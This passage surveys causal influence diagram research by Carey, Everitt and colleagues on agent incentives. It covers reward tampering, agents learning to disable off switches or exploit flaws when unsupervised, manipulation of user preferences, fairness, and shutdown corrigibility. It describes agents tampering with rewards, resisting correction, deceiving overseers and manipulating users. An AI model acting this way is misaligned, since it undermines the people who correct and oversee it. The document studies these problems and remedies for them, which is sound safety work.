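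In this model the later opinions have no value of control, because the algorithm would still get only 7 clicks if it could set them directly. The two concepts are distinct in a given model, although any variable that passes the diagram test for an instrumental control incentive also passes the one for value of control.

Carey and colleagues caution that removing an agent's incentive to control a variable achieves little if the agent still has an incentive to control a proxy, another variable that changes with it. For example, an algorithm with no incentive to radicalise users might still have an incentive to make them angry, and so choose much the same posts.

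### Why the arrows have to be causal

If one reverses the arrow between rain and the forecast in the umbrella diagram, the diagram still shows value of information but no longer shows the response incentive. Rain then has no path to the umbrella decision, so the diagram would wrongly rule out a response to the weather.

Carey gives a small example for control incentives. The decision D is 0 or 1, and a second variable W always equals D. In one model the utility is U = W + D. In the other it is U = 2D, and there is no arrow from W to U. Both models produce the same data under every policy, since U equals 2D in each. The best decision in both is D = 1, with a utility of 2.

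The two models have different control incentives. In the first, if W took the value it would have had under decision 0, the utility would be 0 + 1 = 1, so there is an instrumental control incentive on W. In the second, the utility would still be 2, so there is no such incentive. If D is a choice of posts and W is the user's opinions, no amount of data from the running system can show whether the recommender gains by changing people's opinions. Someone would have to change W independently of D, or know from another source what determines the utility.

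In a 2019 paper cited by Carey and colleagues, John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt, who are outside the group, similarly argue that one can't infer incentives without causal assumptions. Everitt and colleagues write in their blog post that it is an open question which types of incentive this holds for.

### How the definitions changed

The 2019 paper used only two concepts, observation incentives and intervention incentives, which were value of information and value of control under other names. A year later, Carey and colleagues pointed out that these names were misleading. Under the 2019 definitions, a chess program has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation even if it can do nothing to bring that about, and a pilot has an observation incentive for altitude even if the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. The definitions measured how much an agent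 would gain from information or control it lacks, but they overstated the incentives that shape its behaviour.

The 2020 paper therefore introduced response incentives and control incentives, which compare what the agent does with what it could have done. *Agent Incentives* (2021) kept all four concepts. It went back to decision analysts' names for the two older ones, and renamed control incentives "instrumental control incentives" because the agent influences the variable as a means to utility. It also shortened the test for response incentives, replacing three conditions with a single path in the minimal reduction.

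A long version, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2025, after Carey had included it in his thesis. Its main addition is the impact incentive, which covers an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence serves the agent's utility or is a side effect. For example, a recommender scored on predicted clicks has no instrumental control incentive on its users' opinions, but the posts it recommends may still shift those opinions, which would matter to users even if the shift was accidental.

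Measuring an agent's impact also requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Carey illustrates one measure with a twin graph, which shows the actual world beside a hypothetical one with the same background factors. An agent can affect only variables downstream of its decision, so a designer can rule out an impact on any others.

### Several decisions

Most agents make more than one decision. The blog post describes two ways to apply the single-decision results to them. The first is to hold the policy fixed at every decision but one, which is unrealistic when the other decisions would adapt to the hypothetical change in the definition, such as a new observation. The second is to treat the whole series of decisions as one. This works for a single agent, but it can't show which decision an incentive belongs to.

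In 2022 van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt proved the first complete criterion for value of information in diagrams with several decisions, in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*. The criterion applies to soluble diagrams, roughly those where one can work backwards from the last decision to the first, finding the best rule for each without knowing which rules the earlier decisions follow. To test for solubility, one gives each decision a new parent that represents its policy. The diagram is soluble if the decisions can be ordered so that, for each of them, the policies of all earlier decisions are d-separated from the utilities downstream of it, given that decision and its observations. The group also calls this property sufficient recall.

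Suppose the umbrella owner hears the forecast at night and writes a note, and in the morning remembers only what the note says. The best rule for the umbrella depends on the code used in the note, since a cross might mean rain or dry weather. The owner cannot settle the code first, because the best code depends on how the owner will read it in the morning, so the diagram is insoluble. If the owner hears the forecast again in the morning, the note no longer matters and the diagram becomes soluble.

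In a soluble diagram, the criterion deletes unneeded arrows repeatedly instead of once. For example, an early decision may matter only through something a later decision observes. If the later decision can ignore that observation, deleting its arrow cuts the early decision off from utility, so everything the early decision observes becomes useless too. An arrow from a chance node into a decision can have value exactly when it remains after all possible deletions. To test a variable that the agent doesn't yet observe, one first adds an arrow from it to the decision and checks that the diagram is still soluble.

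Completeness is much harder to prove for several decisions than for one. If the path from an observation to the utility runs through a later decision, the proof must also give the agent a reason to use what it observes at that decision. This requires another path, which may run through yet another decision. Van Merwijk and colleagues organise these paths into a structure they call a tree of systems. They also transform the diagram into a simpler one while preserving its structure, so that an observation shown to be valuable in the simpler diagram is also valuable in the original.

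For insoluble diagrams, there is only a partial result. Rules for proving that an observation is useless already existed, but nobody knew whether they covered every case. In his thesis, Carey proves that in many graphs where the strongest of these rules fails to show that an observation is useless, the observation can be valuable. His proof builds models whose variables carry a separate piece of information for each path they lie on. In 2024 he described the result as a step towards a complete criterion. It remains open whether the existing rules identify every useless observation in the remaining graphs.

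## What did the analysis say about reward tampering, manipulation and shutdown?

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) was an early use of the diagrams to compare whole proposals for safe AGI. It represents the proposals as diagrams that show what a system optimizes and the causal relationships its designers assume.

Some proposals don't fit this treatment. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) adds a safety layer to an agent, but the same diagram describes the agent with or without the layer. The two versions must therefore differ in their probabilities or rewards, which the arrows don't show. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly reports that indifference methods, which adjust an agent's reward so that it gains nothing by avoiding correction, were much harder to draw than expected.

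The group had more success with narrower problems, where the remedy is usually to add or remove an arrow in the causal diagram. The evidence in the five papers below consists of proofs, toy environments and small simulations, and it is unclear how far anyone has since tried the proposals on current systems.

### Tampering with the reward

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A program called the reward function computes the reward, and the designers hope that collecting it means doing the task. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues asked when a capable agent would gain by interfering with this process.

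The agent could tamper with the reward function, or with the feedback people use to correct it. Rats in a 1954 experiment did something similar when they kept pressing a button that stimulated the brain's pleasure centre, even forgetting to eat. The agent could also tamper with the information the function receives. For example, a self-driving car might find a GPS bug that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. Both differ from exploiting a badly written reward function, which an agent can do without tampering.

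Everitt and colleagues illustrate tampering with the function in a small grid where the agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but they mistakenly start it with d = −1 and r = +1. If it steps on the user's square, the user corrects the numbers to d = +1 and r = −1. Two other squares let the agent switch the numbers itself. The best policy for a standard agent is to set both numbers to +1 and collect everything.

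The designers want the agent to earn reward along the diagram's path action → state → reward. The diagram also contains the path action → later reward function → reward, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the reward function.

One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to judge its plans by its current reward function. If S_t is the state of the world at time t and F_t is the reward function at that time, a standard agent at time k maximizes the sum of F_t(S_t) over future times. The redesigned agent maximizes the sum of F_k(S_t), so changing a later reward function doesn't directly raise its score.

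The agent may still have an indirect reason to protect its reward function. If the user corrects the function tomorrow, the agent will pursue a different goal from then on, which is bad by the standard of its current reward function. An agent that plans for this has an incentive to influence its reward function, along the path action → later reward function → later action → state → reward. In the grid, it avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if its goal will never change lacks this incentive, so it doesn't avoid the user, gets corrected and collects diamonds.

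Another remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its goal. In direct learning, the agent's reward depends on what the user really wants. The agent can't influence those wishes, and it treats the user's corrections as evidence of them. In the counterfactual design, the agent pursues the reward function it would have had under some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there.

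| Design | Best policy in the grid | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | Sets both numbers to +1, collects everything | Tampers |
| Current reward function, plans for changes | Avoids the user, collects rocks | Resists correction |
| Current reward function, ignores changes | Accepts correction, collects diamonds | Doesn't protect its reward function from accidents |
| Direct learning | Visits the user, then collects diamonds | Needs an accurate model of how corrections relate to wishes |
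| Counterfactual reward function | Predicts the correction, collects diamonds | Must predict what would have happened, and may ignore a real correction |

Direct learning and the counterfactual design both leave the agent with an incentive to gather information about the goal. This is usually welcome, but the agent might do it by forcefully interrogating the user.

The guarantees also depend on assumptions that appear as missing arrows in the diagrams. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if other people can read the function, because the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues concede that many real settings may not fully satisfy their assumptions, but say that knowing the assumptions lets a designer judge each case.

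Tampering with inputs needs different remedies. In a second version of the grid, the agent sees only four squares and can place fake diamonds in its own view. It gets the most reward by filling its view with fakes and going to the goal area. If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason not to blind it, because it would lose information too, but it no longer has that reason if the cameras are separate.

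The reward could instead depend on the whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a reward function can give reward only for histories that match this policy, so tampering brings none. This proves that a suitable function exists, but anyone who knew the policy could program the agent to follow it. A more practical idea, from Bill Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that has taped fake diamonds to its lens can still keep track of where the real ones are. For this to work, the reward function must be able to interpret the beliefs, and the observations must sometimes reveal how the task is going. Further training can change how the agent encodes its beliefs, so the agent must plan as if its present encoding will last. Otherwise it may have an incentive to prevent the change.

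Everitt and colleagues gave pseudo-code for these agents and worked out what an optimal one would do, but left building and testing scalable versions to later work. In 2020, Kumar, Everitt, Krakovna and others introduced REALab, a framework for tampering experiments. This work doesn't show that the designs would work in today's large models. Even if they did, they would remove only the incentive to tamper, and designers would still have to write a good reward function.

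### Learning while a person overrides the agent

Whether an agent accepts correction can also depend on its learning rule. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied agents whose chosen action may differ from the one carried out, for example because a supervisor steps in. They described the override as a function that takes the agent's whole policy and the current state and returns the probabilities of the actions carried out.

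Their diagram has arrows from the override rule to both the policy and the actions. In this model, the agent can get around the supervisor in two ways. It can steer towards situations where overrides hinder it less, for instance by disabling an off switch, or it can shape its policy to avoid triggering them.

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard learning rules that keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after action a in state s. After each step, both move the estimate towards

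reward + γ × (value of the next state),

where γ is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning takes the value of the next state to be the highest Q in that state, as if the agent will be free to choose its best action. A future override therefore never makes a state look worse. Sarsa uses the Q of the next action instead, which becomes ambiguous once someone can override that action. If it uses the action that the policy would have chosen ("virtual Sarsa"), it learns to ignore overrides, as Q-learning does. If it uses the action that takes place ("empirical Sarsa"), states where overrides are costly look bad, and the agent learns to avoid them.

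Without overrides, Q-learning, virtual Sarsa and empirical Sarsa all lead to an optimal policy. Langlois and Everitt proved that with overrides, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa still converge to the values that would be correct if nobody intervened. The proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, which overrides can prevent. Empirical Sarsa may have no stable solution when there are overrides.

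They also tested evolution strategies, which try variations of a policy and keep those that earn the most reward. The method assumes nothing about why a policy does well, so it favours any trick that works.

In their main experiment, an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real, and gets the opposite of its choice 10% of the time. In the simulation, the agent receives a reward of 0 for completing the task and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward function. In the real task, the rewards are 2 and 3. When the agent is in the real task, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3 points of reward.

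Q-learning assigns the real task a value of 3, the reward for exploiting it without interruption, and keeps choosing it even though the supervisor always steps in. Empirical Sarsa learns that the real task ends in −3 and chooses the simulation. Evolution strategies find a policy that behaves well in the simulation and exploits the real task. Each method's policy was the same across its 100 runs of 10 million steps. The average rewards in the table follow from the payoffs. An agent that chose the real task and always completed it honestly would average 1.8.

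| Method | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

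The last two columns come from small grids that Langlois and Everitt adapted from earlier work by Jan Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent passes a bottle of whisky, and drinking it gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random. Agents that leave the switch alone also drink the whisky, because their training methods ignore any difference between the action the agent chose and the one it actually took. Designers can get the right behavior in both grids only if they can treat the whisky's effect as a change in the world and the supervisor's intervention as an override of the agent's action.

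The main text gives 15 runs for these grids and the appendix gives 10, and some runs of virtual Sarsa switched back and forth between strategies at the off switch. The main experiment is cleaner evidence. It also contradicts an earlier explanation by Leike and colleagues, that the difference depends on whether a method learns from the policy it is following, because virtual Sarsa does so and still behaves like Q-learning.

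An agent that ignores overrides earns less, and it won't learn to avoid damaging itself. Langlois and Everitt still consider it arguably the best of the four agents in the main experiment, because its failed attempts show the supervisor that the reward is flawed.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) later redrew the diagram because the arrow from the override to the policy could suggest that the agent observes the override when it acts. In the new diagram, the agent observes only the state, and the override comes between its decision and the next state.

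These results do not carry over directly to current language models. Developers usually train these models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy itself instead of learning a table of values. In one further experiment, Langlois and Everitt tried REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method. It behaved differently from all the other methods, and they left the explanation to future work.

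### Ignoring the gain from changing people

It is hard to specify in a reward function which preferences a recommender's users should have. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed leaving this question open and removing the agent's incentive to influence preferences. They call a variable delicate if it is both hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. Examples include political beliefs and the agent's own reward function.

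In the diagram, the agent's action affects reward partly through the delicate variables and partly through other paths. The proposal is to train the agent only on the effect that runs through the other paths. Write Z(a) for how the delicate variables would develop after action a, and ā for a default action. An ordinary agent maximizes E[U(a, Z(a))], while the redesigned one maximizes

E[U(a, Z(ā))].

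In the earlier example of the moderate user, when balanced posts are the default, polarising posts score 4 clicks instead of 7. Balanced posts score 5, so the agent shows those.

Farquhar and colleagues first tried the idea on an agent that must reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. The redesigned agent computes its reward as if the person will stay on the path, so it takes the long way and gets 1.

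In another version, the agent took a random action 10% of the time and sometimes pushed the person in by accident. It then took the short way, since pushing was no longer necessary. Its average reward rose to 1.43. With a penalty of 11 for pushing, it would have scored 0.9, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent.

The larger experiment used a simulated platform designed by David Krueger and colleagues, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Small neural networks with one layer of 100 units recommended articles for 2,000 steps. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. Every 10 steps, copies of the best recommenders replaced the worst. This selection favoured recommenders that made their users' tastes more predictable.

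Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences, but not loyalty, as delicate, since they saw nothing wrong with winning loyalty through good service. They changed the score used for selection so that it no longer counted gains from altered preferences. Across 100 runs, preferences drifted less than with ordinary training, and accuracy and loyalty were about the same. They plotted the drift but didn't state its size. The change added less than 15% to training time.

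To compute the new score, the designer has to know how preferences would have developed naturally. The experiment compared three ways of estimating this: simulating a recommender that picked articles at random, assuming that each user's favourite topic would become slightly more popular at every step, and freezing preferences at their starting values. The simulation worked marginally better than the other two, but it requires a good model of how users change.

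Experiments alone can't provide that model for effects over several steps. An action changes the rest of the world, such as which users are active, and those changes affect both the reward and the users' preferences. The designer needs to keep the effect on the reward and remove the effect on preferences, which means combining two histories that never occur together. A simulator can do this, but doing it with real users requires further assumptions.

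Removing the incentive also doesn't prevent accidental influence. In the simulation, even random recommendations changed people's preferences, and accurate ones changed them faster because they showed the same topics more often. The method is therefore safe only where unintended influence does little harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They admit that stability is hard to prove, and point out that earlier proposals also depend on it, including those that use a current or counterfactual reward function to prevent tampering.

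The results come from simulated users who change their minds according to simple rules. They show that the method can remove the incentive in a system whose workings are known, but a test on a real platform would also have to measure beliefs and preferences that nobody observes directly.

### Unfair predictions from fair labels

Some systems treat people badly without influencing anything, because of what they infer. People often blame this on unfair training data. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, showed that a model can be unfair even if its labels, the outcomes it learns to predict, are fair. They measured how much unfairness the model adds:

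|gap between groups in the predictions| − |gap between groups in the labels|.

Each gap is the difference in average outcome between two groups, such as men and women. A positive result means the model has widened the gap.

In one example, a model predicts who will pass a hiring test from whether the applicant studied maths or statistics. Among the applicants, 80% of men and 20% of women studied maths. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.012. If training rewards only the right yes-or-no answer, the best model predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. The gap between its predictions for men and women is then 0.6, which is 0.588 larger than the real gap. If training instead rewards accurate probabilities, the best model predicts 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, and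 adds nothing to the gap.

The diagram has the same form as the grade predictor's. Ashurst and colleagues proved that a diagram allows training to encourage added unfairness exactly when an input that can help the prediction is not d-separated from the sensitive attribute. The degree is such an input in the hiring example. The condition is easy to meet because most useful facts about people have some connection to gender or race.

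Under a training score that makes the average outcome the best prediction, such as mean squared error, the incentive also requires that the sensitive attribute be missing from the inputs and have value of information. Giving the model the attribute therefore removes the incentive, contrary to the common view that a model is fairer if it isn't given race or gender.

A second example shows why. A model predicts the result of a final music test from an initial test that is biased against women. Men and women have equal aptitude and do equally well in the final test. All men with high aptitude pass the initial test, but only 90% of women with high aptitude do. Among people with low aptitude, 5% of both men and women pass. Without knowing a candidate's gender, the model can't correct for the bias. The initial result is a collider, since both aptitude and gender influence it, so observing it makes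 gender informative about aptitude. The best model adds a gap of 0.05 between men and women when it is trained to give yes-or-no answers, and 0.04 when it is trained with mean squared error. If gender is an input, the model trained with mean squared error adds no gap.

The remedy raises the prediction for women who fail the initial test (from 0.1 to 0.14) but slightly lowers it for women who pass (from 0.905 to 0.903), because passing is weaker evidence of aptitude for women. The developer may also have legal reasons not to use the attribute. The problem can return if someone later uses a cut-off to turn the probabilities into yes-or-no decisions.

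A total gap can also hide unfairness along one path. Suppose human reviewers value maths and statistics degrees equally, at 5 points, but give men one point more and women one point less. A model that sees only the degree learns to score mathematicians at 5.6 and statisticians at 4.4, because most statisticians are women. The total gap shrinks from 2 to 0.72, but the model penalises statistics degrees, which the reviewers valued as highly as maths degrees. Ashurst and colleagues therefore also defined the added effect along chosen paths and gave a similar graphical condition for it.

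To see how often the problem arises, Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random six-variable models that met each condition. The best predictor added a gap of more than 0.01 in 20% of cases when training scored yes-or-no answers, and in 16% when it scored averages. The diagram test therefore raises many false alarms. The researchers demonstrated the test on invented examples and random models. Confirming that a current hiring or lending system adds unfairness would require data on its actual outcomes.

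### Shutting down on request

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) considered a capable chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might manipulate users so that they don't ask it to stop, or open a new window after they do. Safety researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction and doesn't undermine it. Carey and Everitt wanted a precise definition of corrigibility for the simplest kind of correction, a request to shut down.

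Their diagram contains the path

first decision → human's request → second decision → shutdown → human's utility.

The agent can influence the shutdown request through its first decision and respond to it through its second. Shutdown is a separate variable because an agent may try to obey and fail, for example if it has already created other agents that keep running. Utility here measures how well things go for the human, unlike in most of the group's diagrams, and zero means a neutral outcome.

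Carey and Everitt define three conditions. An agent is obedient if it always shuts down, along with any agents it has created, when asked to. A human is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever, given what they know, it has a higher expected utility than letting the agent continue. An agent is cautious if the expected utility of shutting it down is at least zero.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the expected utility for the human is not negative. Consider the situations in which, as far as the human can tell, shutdown would be better. A vigilant human requests it and an obedient agent complies, so the human gets the utility of shutdown. In all other situations, letting the agent continue is expected to be at least as good as shutdown. Averaging over all situations gives

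E[U] ≥ E[U if the agent always shuts down] ≥ 0,

where the last step is caution.

The proof fails if any condition is missing. A disobedient agent can ignore a justified request, and an agent that deceives the human can prevent the request. Caution is needed because an agent could make itself so indispensable that switching it off would do 10 units of harm, while leaving it on would do 5. A vigilant human would then leave it on and still be harmed.

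Carey and Everitt review three older proposals, none of which guarantees all of this. One of them, utility indifference, gives the agent a compensating reward if someone asks it to shut down, so it gains nothing by influencing the request. But the agent also has no reason to maintain equipment it needs only for shutting down, or to avoid creating agents that won't stop, so obedience can fail. Vigilance can fail too, because the agent has no reason to make sure the human is well informed.

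Causal indifference makes the agent plan as if it could not influence the request. The agent then prepares for every possible request, which addresses the problems with the equipment and the other agents, but it still has no incentive to inform the human.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the agent tries to serve human values that it must learn from what the human does. It obeys a human who always gives the best instructions, but it may disobey a less rational human, or disobey because its initial assumptions about human values are wrong. This is a serious weakness, since correction matters most when the agent is mistaken. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that relies directly on vigilance and caution, so its usefulness depends on how well designers can approximate these concepts.

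The guarantee has limits even when the conditions hold. An agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, if the overall effect is good enough for a vigilant human to let it continue. The conditions also require constant supervision, and an agent that meets them with one human may not meet them with another. Carey and Everitt therefore consider an alternative, an agent that shuts down whenever it should, whether or not anyone asks. Such an agent needs no supervision, but it could manipulate the human and reverse their instructions, as long as it works out for itself when to stop.

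Carey and Everitt support their results with proofs and toy examples. They define the conditions by the agent's behaviour partly because behaviour is easier to test than intentions, which would require looking inside the system or making assumptions about its design. Testers could check obedience in a current chatbot by issuing shutdown requests and seeing how it responds. Vigilance would be much harder to check, because it depends on what users know and on what the chatbot would have gone on to do.

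## How can an experiment show that a system contains an agent?

Every analysis so far began with a diagram in which the modeller had already labelled some node as a decision. A wrong label can lead to wrong conclusions about incentives, so Kenton, Kumar, Farquhar, Richens, MacDermott and Everitt designed an experiment to determine the label. Their paper, *Discovering Agents*, came out in August 2022 and appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023.

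The group defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would probably charge a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any purpose-made plug, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Both may be ideal for their present surroundings, so to tell them apart an experimenter has to change what their behaviour leads to and see whether they adapt, rather than just watch them.

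### A mouse on an icy floor

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and 25% of the time it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and in the left-hand square otherwise, and the mouse must choose without knowing where it is. The mouse's utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. The diagram is the chain choice → position → cheese.

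If the mouse goes right, it can get the cheese by arriving there when the cheese is on the right, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is on the left. Its chance of success is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it goes left, the chance is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30, so going right is optimal. If someone moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two chances swap and the mouse should go left.

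| Chance of slipping | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Going right yields | Going left yields | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 25% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 75% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 75% | 10% | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 40% | 90% | 0.58 | 0.42 | Right |

In general, if p is the chance of not slipping and q is the chance that the cheese is on the right, going right beats going left by (2p − 1)(2q − 1). The best choice changes only when p or q crosses one half. Kenton and his co-authors write in their online summary of *Discovering Agents* that the mouse will adapt if it knows the ice has become more slippery. With these numbers, it will adapt only if it starts to slip more than half the time. An experimenter who made only small changes would see the mouse go right every time and might conclude that it is something like the rock.

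### Mechanism variables and two kinds of intervention

In the umbrella example, a listener who knew about the prankster behaved differently from one who didn't, although the false forecasts were the same. The group represents this difference with mechanism variables. Each ordinary variable has one, which represents the rule for how that variable depends on its parents. The mechanism for the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for getting the cheese is the odds that the cheese is on the right, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy.

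Mechanism variables can influence one another. The ice and the cheese odds both have arrows to the mouse's policy, because the mouse may choose differently if it knows that either has changed. A mechanised causal graph shows the ordinary variables, their mechanisms and all the arrows between them. Arrows between ordinary variables can't form loops, but arrows between mechanisms can, for example when two players each adapt to the other's policy.

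The arrow from the cheese odds to the policy seems to run backwards in time, because the mouse chooses before it knows whether it will get the cheese, but the arrow makes sense if the mouse has learned the odds from earlier rounds. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the foundations of agency, had already described agents as ways for the future to influence the past, and Kenton and his co-authors point out that their graph fits this description.

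An experimenter can intervene on a mechanism or on an ordinary variable. Suppose the mouse plays the same game many times and learns only from earlier rounds. Changing the ice in every round is an intervention on a mechanism, and the mouse can adapt to it. Lifting the mouse into the left-hand square in a single round, after its habits have settled, is an intervention on an ordinary variable, and the mouse cannot adapt to it. To measure a mechanism such as the policy, the experimenter has to watch many rounds after the learning has finished, and an exact measurement would take infinitely many.

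Dawid had drawn similar variables in his 2002 paper, but he didn't study links among them. Many machine learning researchers assume there are no such links, a principle called independent causal mechanisms. For instance, altitude affects air temperature by the same physical law in every country, however high or low the country is. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and his co-authors argue that this principle fails wherever there is an agent, because the agent's policy changes when the mechanisms that matter to the agent change. They expect it to fail for data about human societies and data that learning agents generate during training.

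### Terminal edges

Both the ice and the cheese odds affect the mouse's policy, but the mouse wants only the cheese, and its position matters as a means of getting it. To separate ends from means, the experimenter changes the rules for a variable's children so that they ignore that variable. This must be an intervention on mechanisms, so that the agent can learn about it.

The paper calls an arrow from the mechanism of a variable W to the mechanism of a variable V a terminal edge if it meets two conditions. V's mechanism must still respond to W's mechanism when W no longer affects its children, and it must stop responding when V no longer affects its own children. The first condition indicates that W matters for its own sake. The second indicates that V was adapting because of its effects, rather than following W's mechanism for some unrelated physical reason.

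The arrow from the cheese odds to the policy is terminal, since getting the cheese has no children in the diagram to cut off. If someone puts the mouse in the right-hand square whatever it chooses, it has no reason to change its policy when the cheese moves.

The arrow from the ice to the policy isn't terminal, because if the mouse got the cheese 90% of the time wherever it ended up, it would no longer have a reason to adapt to the ice.

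### From experiments to a diagram

Algorithm 1 in *Discovering Agents* turns experimental results into a mechanised causal graph. To test for an arrow from W to V, the experimenter changes only W, holds all other variables fixed, and checks whether the probabilities of V change. If they change under at least one setting of the other variables, there is an arrow. Holding the other variables fixed ensures that the influence is direct. For example, the mouse's choice affects its chance of getting the cheese only through its position, so there is no arrow from the choice to the cheese.

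The mouse example has three ordinary variables and three mechanisms, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test. The tests find seven arrows. Two connect the ordinary variables in a chain, one leads from each of the three mechanisms to its own variable, and two lead from the other mechanisms, the ice and the cheese odds, to the policy. The algorithm then checks that each ordinary variable has exactly one mechanism and that no ordinary variable influences a mechanism. If either check fails, it stops with an error. Otherwise, it tests whether each arrow between mechanisms is terminal.

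Algorithm 2 uses the terminal edges to identify agents. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leads out of its mechanism. All other variables are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. In the mouse example, the algorithm labels the choice a decision, the cheese a utility and the position a chance node, which gives the diagram a modeller would have drawn by hand. In a chain of three variables with no agent, the mechanisms don't influence one another, so the algorithm finds no decisions or utilities and returns an ordinary causal graph.

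Algorithm 3 works in the opposite direction. It starts from a diagram with labelled decisions and utilities and adds the mechanism variables and the arrows among them. It draws an arrow from a variable's mechanism to a policy if the d-separation test that the group uses for soluble diagrams finds an open path.

Kenton and his co-authors prove that Algorithms 2 and 3 undo each other under certain conditions. One condition is that any mechanism with an incoming arrow also has an incoming terminal edge. Without it, translating a mechanised graph into an influence diagram loses information, because the diagram can't represent an arrow into a mechanism that isn't a policy.

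### A gap in the earlier incentive analysis

The lost information can matter for safety. *Agent Incentives* proposed scoring a content recommender on clicks predicted from users' original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. In *Discovering Agents*, Everitt and his co-authors show that this depends on how the engineers obtain the predictions. If they fit the prediction model to past users' clicks, which is common practice, then the way people react to posts shapes the predictions, and the predictions shape the recommender's policy. The mechanised graph contains the path

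how users' opinions react → how clicks are predicted → policy.

The recommender would therefore adapt to how its posts change people, although the ordinary diagram shows no path from the later opinions to the utility. *Agent Incentives* probably assumes that the predictions come from another source, in which case its original conclusion holds. But both versions have the same influence diagram, so the diagram alone can't show whether the system is safe.

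Everitt and his co-authors conclude that one can trust the graphical criteria for incentives only if no mechanisms other than policies have incoming arrows. They consider this assumption reasonable in many cases, since researchers often assume that all mechanisms are independent. Designers can still check whether a specific system meets the condition, and a recommender whose click model comes from user data fails it. The paper also corrects a misleading diagram of a learning system with two parts, an actor and a critic.

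### The assumptions behind the theorem

The main theorem in *Discovering Agents* states that Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 returns the correct influence diagram of a system that meets five assumptions:

1. Every decision affects at least one of its agent's utilities, and each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from those of other agents.
2. Agents maximise expected utility in every situation, whatever changes the experimenter makes to the mechanisms.
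3. An agent with several equally good policies always prefers them in the same order, so it never switches without a reason.
4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal edges.
5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic rule, and the agent can learn of the change.

The proof begins with a decision D. Since D affects one of its agent's utilities, a path of arrows leads from D to some utility U without passing through another of the agent's utilities. The experimenter makes each variable on the path copy the one before it, so that U equals the agent's choice, 0 or 1. An agent that maximises expected utility chooses 1. The experimenter then reverses the rule for U, and the agent switches to 0. Its policy therefore responds to the mechanism of U, even if U affects nothing else.

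Next, the experimenter cuts D off from its children. All policies are now equally good, and an agent with a fixed order of preference keeps choosing the same one however the mechanism of U changes. This makes the arrow from that mechanism to the policy terminal, so Algorithm 2 correctly labels D a decision and U a utility.

The proof also has to show that no other variable is labelled a utility. Suppose W isn't a utility, and the experimenter cuts it off from its children and holds all the other mechanisms fixed. Changing W's mechanism then can't change the agent's expected utility, so the agent keeps its policy and there is no terminal edge from W's mechanism.

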